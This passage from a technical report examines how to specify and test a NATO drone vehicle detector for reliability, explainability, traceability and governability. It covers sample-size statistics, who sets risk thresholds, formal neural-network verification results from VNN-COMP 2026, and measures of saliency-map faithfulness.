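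Resilience is one of the entries that a system could fail. The working group defines it as the ability to recover quickly after an incident and measures it by the mean time to recovery, so a buyer only has to add a limit, such as ten minutes. The mean can hide the worst case, since nine recoveries of one minute and one of 51 minutes average six minutes and would pass. The measure also works better for crashes than for the typical failure of a learned component. If the detector freezes, timing starts at once, but if it begins to miss trucks in the snow, timing starts only when somebody notices.

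Reliability has five metrics: performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, the ability to recognise data that is very different, the quality of the model's confidence estimates, and resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered. A system could fail any of these once someone sets a limit and chooses the test data. To meet the metric for confidence estimates, for example, if the detector is 90% sure that each of 1,000 marks is a vehicle, roughly 900 of them should be vehicles. But the working group sets no limits and does not explain whether a system has to do well on all five.

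That omission matters because the five metrics don't all improve together. The working group took them from CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, which summarises a Stanford laboratory's experiments on more than 500 models. The models recognised animal species, cancer in medical images and types of land use in satellite images. Almost all the changes to training that the researchers tried improved only one metric at a time. The most promising exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which improved the results more broadly. They advised against a single specification or test for reliability. A supplier who reports only the best of five results has therefore shown little about the other four, so a requirement should name the metrics that matter for the mission and set a limit for each.

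For explainability, the working group proposes to measure how relevant a piece of information is to basic questions such as why, how and what for. The method comes from Sovrano and Vitali's *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021). Their software breaks a text into small statements, discards near-duplicates and uses a language model to score how well each statement answers each question about each topic that needs explaining. It adds up the scores for each pair of question and topic, then averages the totals over topics and then over question types. In an example about heart disease, the sentence "angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29, while a sentence about a journal accepting an article scores zero. In user studies with more than 190 participants, Sovrano and Vitali found that explainability changed in line with the scores.

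A score of 0.29 is neither a pass nor a fail, because Sovrano and Vitali designed the metric to compare one body of information with another. The buyer would have to invent a pass mark. A more serious problem for certification is that the method assumes the information is correct, and they point out that a high-quality explanation can still be false. Suppose the detector's manual claims that it recognises trucks by their wheels, when it actually responds to their shadows. The manual could score as well as a true one, and it would mislead analysts most at noon, when shadows are short. The developer could also raise the score by writing a longer manual. The metric could help check whether a manual leaves out topics, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the detector.

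The governability entry copies NATO's principle and adds seven example metrics: tracking where data came from, data quality, the percentage of projects that follow ethical guidelines, downtime and failure rates, security incidents, incident response time, and stakeholder satisfaction. Several of these measure an organisation more than a particular system. None directly measures whether an operator can disengage the system, so an agency could score 100% on ethical guidelines while using a detector that its operators cannot switch off. Incident response time comes closest to NATO's wording, and a system could fail it if the buyer specified which incidents count and who has to respond.

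For traceability, the catalogue lists activities, such as logging, periodic audits and documentation for each phase, instead of a metric. An inspector could fail a project for not keeping logs, but the list doesn't specify what the logs must allow an investigator to find out. Across these entries, the catalogue is more useful for choosing measures than as a standard, because a project team still has to supply the thresholds, conditions and responsible people.

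### Four requirements for the vehicle detector

The following requirements fill in those parts for the vehicle detector. The numbers, including the times and sample sizes, are illustrative.

- Reliability: In daylight images taken from 500 to 1,000 metres in clear weather, without snow on the ground, the detector misses fewer than 1% of vehicles, shown at 95% confidence. Testers from outside the project check this on images that the developer has never seen, after every retraining and every three months. The project lead must withdraw the detector if it fails.
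- Explainability: After the standard training course, 20 analysts each see 40 new images, some of them from outside the approved conditions. The detector missed a vehicle in half of the images. The analysts predict which ones, and on average they are right at least 80% of the time. The head of training answers for the result.
- Traceability: An inspector from outside the project picks 50 images at random from the past 12 months of flights. For all 50, the inspector can find the detector's output, the version that produced it, the record of its training data and the name of the person who approved it. Finding these takes no more than one working day per image, and rerunning the version gives the same output. The project's records manager answers for the result.
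- Governability: In 60 unannounced trials during normal shifts, testers feed the detector corrupted images. In at least 57 trials, the operator removes the detector's marks from the shared display within 30 seconds of the first corrupted image, and the analysts continue the search by eye. The unit's commander answers for the result.

In the first requirement, "95% confidence" means that testers must use enough vehicles that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. That takes about 300 vehicles, even if the detector finds them all. A detector that marks every rock and roof as a vehicle would pass, because it would miss nothing, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, such as no more than one per 20 images. The testers have to decide in advance whether a truck half hidden under a tree counts as a vehicle, or they will argue about it after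 the results are in. Repeating the test brings the requirement closer to NIST's meaning of reliability, because a single test would show accuracy only on one day.

The explainability requirement tests people, on the reading that a system is "appropriately understandable" if its users can predict where it will fail. An analyst who guesses will be right about half the time, so a score of 80% shows real knowledge, although that knowledge may come more from experience with the detector than from any explanation it provides. In NIST's terms, this is nearer to interpretability (the meaning of an output in its context) than to explainability (the mechanism behind it). Probasco argues that an operator under stress mostly needs interpretability. She also points out that the American demand for "appropriate understanding" raises the question of which service members must qualify, and how, before they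 may act on a system's output. An engineer investigating a pattern of errors would want to know more about the mechanism, and would need a different requirement.

In the traceability test, the inspector samples images rather than the detector's marks so that the sample can include vehicles the detector missed. The test requires all 50 records because a missing one may be the one an investigator needs, though a project with old equipment might reasonably argue for 48. The test does not measure how well the detector performs.

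The governability requirement covers both noticing a problem and acting on it, because an operator who can shut the system down in two seconds but takes ten minutes to see that something is wrong has not met NATO's principle. The requirement does not prescribe a design, so the developer could improve the display or add a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the system in use and raises an alarm when a limit is crossed. The test's difficulty depends on which fault the testers choose. Corrupted images are fairly easy to spot, but a detector that runs normally and performs badly over unfamiliar terrain gives the operator much less to notice.

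### Who may set a threshold

Someone had to choose the 1% limit in the reliability requirement, because no measurement could have produced it. The detector gives each possible vehicle a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it marks one. Lowering that cut-off finds more trucks but also marks more sheds. Suppose that in a test with 10,000 vehicles, one setting misses 80 and gives 900 false alarms, while another misses 150 and gives 200 false alarms. Only the first meets the 1% limit. Missed vehicles mainly endanger the soldiers who rely on the detector, whereas false alarms, if the marks feed into targeting, mainly endanger people in or near the sheds. A statistician can describe what each setting does, but choosing between them means deciding how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

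NIST leaves this decision to others. *Framing Risk* (2023) says that NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. It is part of the framework's first version, which NIST is now revising. NIST considers acceptable risk to depend heavily on context and expects organisations to follow existing rules for their sector or, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. For most uses of learned components in defence, NATO has published no numerical rules that a project could follow.

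Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for a threshold: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. For the detector, the first might mean the miss rate of analysts working without it. Hu and colleagues built their method on comparison with people, but NIST warns that this comparison is difficult to make systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from humans. An analyst and a detector with the same average miss rate can pose different risks, because a tired analyst may miss trucks at random, whereas a detector may miss every truck of one type, and the enemy can learn which type that is.

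Testers take even a well-founded threshold as given. In AMLAS, the safety argument for a learned component includes an explicit assumption that the requirements assigned to it are correct, and the argument for the whole system has to justify that assumption. If the limit was badly chosen, a detector can meet it in properly run tests and still leave the patrol in danger.

Developers can advise on what is achievable and testers on what they can measure, but neither has the authority to accept risk on behalf of soldiers or civilians. That authority would normally rest with the defence ministry or the armed forces for an Ally's own equipment, and would have to rest with someone within NATO for systems in the NATO Enterprise. The 2021 strategy states that NATO will conduct "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI, which would be a natural time to set thresholds, but it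 does not name who decides. Letting each commander set them would keep the decision close to the mission, but could also expose it to pressure to get a system into use, and Allies would end up with thresholds they cannot compare. A common minimum for each type of use, which commanders may tighten, seems more workable.

When a limit is set matters as much as who sets it. If the project lead sees a miss rate of 1.4% and then sets the limit at 1.5%, the detector could not have failed. The self-assessments that NATO's review board expects from project leads are especially vulnerable to this, since the same person could set the limit and judge the result. Someone other than the project lead should record the limit before the test begins.

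An authorized officer may still decide to use a detector that failed at 1.4%, because flying without one would be worse. That can be a sound decision, as long as the record shows the threshold, the result and the officer's name.

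## Calculation, testing and proof of reliability

Once someone has recorded a limit of 1% missed vehicles, testers can use a short formula to calculate how many vehicles they must test to show that the detector meets it. The number is practical for a 1% limit but grows quickly as the limit gets stricter, and the result holds only for the conditions and detector version tested. Formal verification methods prove that a network has a property for every input in a defined region, so testers don't need to sample within that region. These methods have improved a lot, but for image detectors the regions are still tiny compared with the variation in a drone camera's images over a day.

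### The number of tests

Suppose the detector misses each vehicle with the same probability p, and misses are independent. It then finds all of n vehicles with probability (1 − p)^n and misses at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% therefore has a 63% chance of missing at least one of the next 100 vehicles. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the same model to calculate the chance of at least one failure in n inputs.

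For a certificate, the testers want a detector with a miss rate of p or worse to get through the test without a miss only rarely, with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07, so the detector has to find 299 vehicles out of 299. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and showing one below 0.01% requires 29,956. For small p, the number of tests is about 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests.

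A test that allows no misses is hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-vehicle test only 22% of the time. Butler and Finelli distinguish the producer's risk, that a good system fails, from the consumer's risk, that a bad one passes. The formula controls only the consumer's risk. Testers can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a miss or two and testing more vehicles, with the consumer's risk still at 5%:

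| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 vehicles, see one miss and then continue to 473, a detector that misses exactly 1% of vehicles has a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. This is another reason to write down the whole plan in advance, as well as the limit.

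The chance that a certified detector is good enough also depends on how many of the submitted detectors are, so it can be well below 95% even when the test gives 95% confidence. Suppose suppliers submit 100 detectors, of which 95 have a miss rate of 1% and five have a rate of 0.1%. On average, about 4.7 of the 95 worse detectors and 3.7 of the five better ones would pass the 299-vehicle test. More than half of the certificates would then go to detectors that did not meet the requirement. The example is extreme, but a certifier who knows that most products in a field are poor should require more than 95% confidence.

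### Ten conditions

The reliability requirement covered daylight images in clear weather without snow. A unit that also flies at dusk, in fog and over snow might have to test ten separate conditions. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each requires 10 × 299 = 2,990 vehicles.

If 299 vehicles are spread over all ten conditions, with about 30 in each, there are too few to show that a detector meets the limit in every condition. Finding all 30 vehicles in snow shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detector's miss rate there is below 9.5%. A high miss rate in snow may not be visible in the average, just as missed ambulances may not be. With the vehicles spread evenly, a detector that misses nothing in nine conditions and 9% in snow averages 0.9%, which is within the limit.

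The number of vehicles needed also depends on what the certificate states. If the detector must pass in all ten conditions to be certified, 299 vehicles per condition are enough, because a detector that is bad in snow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing the snow test. If the certificate instead lists the conditions in which the detector passed, a detector that misses exactly 1% of vehicles in every condition has about a 40% chance of getting at least one condition listed. Raising the confidence for each condition to 99.5% reduces this to below 5%, but requires 528 vehicles per condition, or 5,280 in total.

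A supplier whose detector is much better than required would still usually fail to earn the all-or-nothing certificate. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% in every condition, one-tenth of the permitted rate, would find all 2,990 vehicles only about one time in 20. Allowing two misses per condition raises its chance of passing to 77%, but the test then needs 6,280 vehicles.

Computers can process this many images quickly, but flying over vehicles in fog and recording where each one stood is expensive. For rare objects, even a large budget may not provide enough images. To show that the detector mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 100,000 for a military truck, testers would need almost 300,000 images of ambulances.

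### Convoys, labels and retraining

The formula is exact only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred trucks in 15 convoys of 20 may not count as 300 tests. If every truck in a convoy has the same paint and stands in the same light, the detector may find all 20 or miss all 20. In the worst case, the testers have run only 15 tests, and 15 successes in a row show only that the miss rate is below 18%. Successive frames from one video are even less independent. Testers could solve the problem by counting one randomly chosen vehicle per flight, but they would then need 299 flights to test 299 vehicles.

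The vehicles also have to be a random sample of what the unit will meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment and may differ considerably from one user to another. At the time, they saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, partly because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is. In war, the enemy also chooses part of the sample. An opponent who learns that the detector misses trucks parked against walls will park them there, and the miss rate measured on a random sample will then be lower than the rate in combat.

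Someone also has to decide what was really in each image. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that as cheaper computers made very long tests feasible, doubts about the test equipment and the "test oracle" (the means of telling right answers from wrong ones) became more important. For the detector, the oracle is usually a person who marked the trucks. If that person overlooked 1% of them and the detector missed only the same ones, the testers would record no misses, even though the detector exceeded the permitted miss rate. Parking the vehicles at known positions avoids this, but then the positions depend on the organisers' judgement of where a truck is likely to stand.

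Retraining further weakens old test results. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair of a single fault could make a program worse by an unlimited amount. They thought the only way to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining changes much more than one repair does, so there is even less reason to carry old results over. A unit that retrained its detector every month and tested it in ten conditions each time would need 35,880 vehicles a year.

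Testers could save some of this work by running the old and new versions on a large set of unlabelled images and asking people to check only the places where the old version marked something and the new one did not. Under the same conditions, the new miss rate can't exceed the old one by more than the share of all real vehicles that are in those places. Testers could also reuse test images, but only if the developer never sees them. Once images of the missed trucks enter the training data, a good score may only show that the detector has learned those images.

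### Accuracy in another country

A group of road-sign networks shows how much accuracy can fall when conditions change. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara trained the networks on photographs of German signs and tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones. They removed the types of sign that the German set lacks, so the networks only had to recognise types of sign they had been trained on, in another form. The figures appear in a report on a competition for verification tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

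One network correctly classified 96.45% of the German signs, 88.17% of the Belgian ones and 81.50% of the Chinese ones. Its error rate was more than three times as high on the Belgian signs as on the German ones, and about five times as high on the Chinese signs. A second network scored 95.28%, 87.78% and 83.90%. If a buyer had set a limit of 5% errors, the first network would pass on German signs, given a large enough sample, but would make more than twice the permitted number of errors on Belgian signs.

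The ranking also changed, with the first network better in Germany and Belgium and the second better in China. A buyer who compared them on German roads would therefore have chosen the worse one for Chinese roads. The buyer would have had little warning from the German results, where the two were only about one percentage point apart.

These networks date from 2023, and most of their parameters can only be +1 or −1, which saves computing power. A larger network trained on signs from many countries would probably lose less. Part of the fall may also come from a different mix of signs rather than from how they look. But a developer of military detectors often has less suitable data than this, because few images exist of the places where a future war will be fought.

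### Failure rates that are too low to test

A limit of 1% may be acceptable for a detector whose output an analyst checks, but some functions need much lower rates. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is less than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a reasonable aim because, even at that rate, the probability that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years is about 0.1. By the formula above, showing that rate at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

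Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is weak evidence of the failure rate.

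Engineers have tried to get round this by extrapolating from earlier failures, since a program fails less often as programmers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total running time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause them until last. Something similar probably happens when developers collect a detector's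 mistakes and train on them.

Another approach is to combine several versions of a program that fail at different times. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

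A project team might also assume that two detectors fail independently. If each misses 1% of vehicles, both would then miss the same vehicle only 0.01% of the time. But networks trained on similar images may well overlook the same truck under netting. Two tests with 299 vehicles each would not reveal this overlap. The testers would have to count the vehicles that both detectors miss, and showing a joint rate below 0.01% again takes 29,956 vehicles. Pairing a camera with a heat sensor makes independence more plausible, though a cold truck in fog could defeat both.

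The 1993 arguments hardly affect a 1% limit for the vehicle detector, because a few hundred or a few thousand tests are feasible. They matter more if a network controls something whose failure kills people, with no human or mechanical backup. Littlewood and Strigini also observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, whereas protection from the system's own faults calls for simple designs. NATO projects may therefore set testable limits, but only by openly accepting more risk.

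In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid. They had shown only how much evidence each claim needs, and they objected to being cited as setting a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and general knowledge about systems of that type. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter in some places. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the one at Sizewell B two decades earlier.

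Critics drew opposite conclusions from the same difficulty. Some practitioners wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults, which they thought wasted resources and invited self-delusion. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, aviation was right to certify software without demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, arguing that limited confidence in a system is useful information and that deploying it anyway should be a decision about acceptable risk. Standards bodies have not fully resolved the tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can very rarely demonstrate very high reliability without great difficulty.

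Littlewood and John Rushby later found a partial solution for systems with two parts, one of them so simple that it may contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that an assessor usually can't know the true probability of a dangerous failure, but that this design allows a simple calculation from what the assessor does know. The chance of failure is roughly no higher than the failure rate of the complex part multiplied by the probability that the simple part has any fault. Suppose the detector wrongly marks a target inside hospital grounds once in 1,000 opportunities, and a short program deletes all marks inside those grounds. If the assessor puts the chance that the short program is faulty at 1%, the combined rate is at most one in 100,000. The 1% is a judgement, though, and the learned detector could hardly be the simple part, since everyone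 expects it to miss something.

### A proof worked by hand

Formal verification uses the arithmetic of the network instead of a sample of its answers. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, and let ReLU(z) equal z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

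and reports a vehicle if y is greater than 0. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both hidden units equal 1, so y = 1 and the network reports a vehicle. The question is whether it would still do so if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker.

If each input varies by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU leaves these ranges unchanged because they are positive. The output y is therefore at least twice the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, or 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4. This is above zero, so the network reports a vehicle for every input in the region, which no finite number of tests could establish because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

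If the inputs vary by up to 0.2, both hidden units range from 0.6 to 1.4, and the lower bound on y becomes 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2. The method can no longer prove that y is positive, even though y is always positive in this region. Both sums are positive there, so y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂, which is lowest at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 1.2, and one pixel can't have both values. In a network with many layers, such errors build up from layer to layer.

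The best tools combine two standard remedies. One is to split the region and repeat the calculation for each piece. Cutting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces gives lower bounds on y of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so y is positive everywhere. The other is to carry formulas such as x₁ − 3x₂ through the network instead of plain ranges, which gives the exact answer of 0.2 here. Both require more computation. A ReLU unit that can be either on or off within the region creates two cases, and 50 such units can create more than a quadrillion combinations, although good tools avoid checking most of them.

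With a variation of 0.3, the property is false. At x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 1 and y is −0.2, so the network fails to detect the vehicle. A verification tool can return a proof, a counterexample like this one, or no answer within the time limit. A certifier should not count a missing answer as either a pass or a failure of the network.

### The verification competition of 2026

Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as "no input in this region changes the answer", and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2025 the regular track had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks (sets of related problems), according to *The 6th International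 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A year later there were 11 teams and 24 regular benchmarks.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. As Ladner and colleagues report, its results differed a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved | Proved | Refuted |
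|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

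The 94% is somewhat inflated, because nearly a third of the problems involve the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the tool solved 91%. "Solved" also includes properties the tool refuted, meaning the network does not have them. It proved only 59% of all the properties.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The tool solved all 18 problems for the network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved only 62% of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, whose internal calculations are harder to bound. For the road-sign networks, no tool proved any property, and the winner found a counterexample in 36 of 45 cases. The permitted changes ranged from 1 to 15 units of brightness per pixel. So a network that was right on more than 96% of German signs was easy to fool with such changes.

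The benchmark closest to the vehicle detector uses YOLO, a well-known design for finding objects in images. The winner solved 66 of its 72 problems, in each case proving that the network still finds the object after any permitted change. But the team that proposed the benchmark had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one, and the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels. An ordinary high-definition frame has more than 700 times as many pixels.

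The competition does not include large language models. The sentence benchmark comes closest, using a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers and a small network to determine from them whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The tools verify only the small network. A proof therefore covers a region of those 30 numbers, and it does not cover a rephrased question that the language model places outside that region. This kind of verification can't yet give NATO guarantees about the commercial models its staff use.

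A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. One of them did so 955 times, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. Even the winner made one mistake, on a benchmark that deliberately hides counterexamples. Two researchers wrote Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it finished second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, but the competition now collects them for its own problems.

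A tool called ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's designers removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. A certifier who received these proofs would want a second tool to confirm them, or a proof that a simple, separate program can check line by line. The organisers would like to require checkable proofs in the long term.

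Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Compressing the detector to fit the drone's processor changes it more than rounding does, and the proof would then apply to a slightly different network from the one running on the drone.

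### Small pixel changes and snow

Most of the image properties in the competition cover every picture in which no pixel differs from a given original by more than a fixed amount, often 1, 2 or 8 levels out of 255. Proving such a property helps against an enemy who can tamper slightly with the image, and it rules out one kind of strange behaviour. But these properties do not cover larger changes such as snow, which may raise the brightness of a dark green roof by 170 levels, from 60 to 230.

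Making the region larger doesn't work. If each pixel may change by 128 levels, the region around every photograph includes the same uniform grey picture, whether or not the photograph shows a truck. To satisfy the property, a detector would have to give every photograph the same answer, so the property is false for any useful detector. The region also contains the snow-covered truck, but nearly all the other pictures in it are meaningless noise. To prove something about snow, someone would have to define the set of all pictures that show this truck in snow. Nobody knows how to write that definition pixel by pixel, which is why developers train a network in the first place.

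Camouflage and new sensors raise the same problem. Netting changes the outline of a truck, and a different camera changes the sharpness, colours and noise of every picture. Even camera movement is difficult to cover. In one benchmark of indoor camera movement, the winning tool solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far smaller than the vibrations of a drone in flight.

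Some researchers try to model real changes more closely by using a second network to generate pictures. In one benchmark, a generator slants handwritten digits, and the tools have to prove that a classifier still reads every digit the generator can produce within a certain range. Six tools solved all 72 problems. Another benchmark uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a given distance ahead of a car. Developers could try the same with snow, and the proof would then cover every picture in a range of the generator's output. Testers would still need real photographs to check whether the generated snow looks like the snow in northern Norway, so the argument for reliability would again depend on a sample.

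Proof can also depend on sampling. A developer can measure the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no small change alters the answer. In the benchmark on networks trained to be easy to verify, one network classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool also proved that changes of up to 2 levels per pixel made no difference. It ran out of time on 6.6%, and for the other 11% or so that the network had classified correctly, a small change was enough to produce a mistake. The 66.0% is an estimate from a sample, like any other test score, and applies only to similar photographs. The proofs also take a lot of computing. For a wider version of this network, the tool ran for more than 16 days in total on images where it timed out after 1,000 seconds each, and the developer would have to repeat the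 whole process after retraining.

Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and return one of five turning instructions. A range of values for these numbers can describe a whole class of encounters. Three tools settled all 186 properties, taking no more than about two minutes on each, although some properties had once taken days. A network that steers a drone or manages its engine may allow similar proofs over a large part of its operating conditions, provided testers separately check the sensors that supply its inputs. If the reliability certificate for the vehicle detector mentions snow, testers still need pictures of vehicles in snow.

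## Experiments on explanations and inspection of records for explainability and traceability

A reliability test counts a detector's mistakes but doesn't show why the detector marked a particular shed as a truck, or which version did so. NATO covers both in one principle, but they need different evidence. Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, which testers can study by experimenting on the model and on the people who use it. Traceability concerns the history of an output, which inspectors can check by asking for records and trying to use them. A team that has kept every training image may still not know why its detector marked the shed, and a simple alarm that everybody understands may leave no record of who changed its threshold.

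### Faithful explanations and helpful explanations

For an image detector, an explanation is usually a saliency map, a copy of the image with highlights on the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A map that highlights a truck's wheels is faithful if the detector relied on the wheels, and helpful if it makes analysts better at their work, for instance at rejecting false detections.

An explanation can seem helpful without being faithful to how the detector works. The manual in the earlier example, for instance, attributes detections to wheels when the detector responds to shadows. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee helpfulness, because an accurate map of 4,000 scattered pixels may mean nothing to an analyst. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) points out that faithfulness is also separate from the detector's accuracy. Explanations are most useful when the detector is bad, because a faithful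 one shows the bad reasons behind its outputs.

How much explanation people need also depends on where they work. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, compares the sea and space domains and concludes that how NATO's principles are put into practice varies significantly with the setting.

### Hiding the parts that mattered

The most direct test of faithfulness is to hide whatever the explanation highlights. The tester notes the detector's score for a picture, covers the highlighted parts and runs the detector again. If the detector relied on those parts, the score should fall. The tester can also cover everything else, in which case the score should stay high.

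Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the two standard measures, which other researchers devised for text. With s for the model's score, they are:

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(highlighted parts only)
comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(everything except the highlighted parts)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Imagine a detector that gives a score of 0.9 if it sees a cab together with wheels, or a shadow together with a cargo bed, and 0.1 otherwise. For a photograph that shows all four parts, two possible explanations would do as follows:

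| Explanation | Score with only these parts | Score without these parts | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cab and wheels" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Cab and shadow" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Cab and wheels" scores better on sufficiency because those parts are enough to trigger a mark, while "cab and shadow" scores better on comprehensiveness because hiding them breaks up both pairs. An analyst who wants to know whether the detector had good grounds for a mark needs the first explanation, but an engineer who wants to know how an enemy could hide a truck learns more from the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves such choices open and that they have to be justified by the purpose of the explanation. If a requirement called for a "faithful" explanation without naming the measure, a supplier could choose whichever measure gave the better result.

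The result also depends on how the tester hides parts of the picture. A black rectangle over the wheels removes them, but it also creates a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three choices that affect such tests: the size of the hidden pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct class.

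One way to deal with the strange pictures is to train a new model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as "remove and retrain". Researchers rank the pixels by supposed importance, delete the highest-ranked share from every picture, retrain the network and measure how far its accuracy falls. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share of deleted pixels. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several popular explanation methods did about as well as a random ranking.

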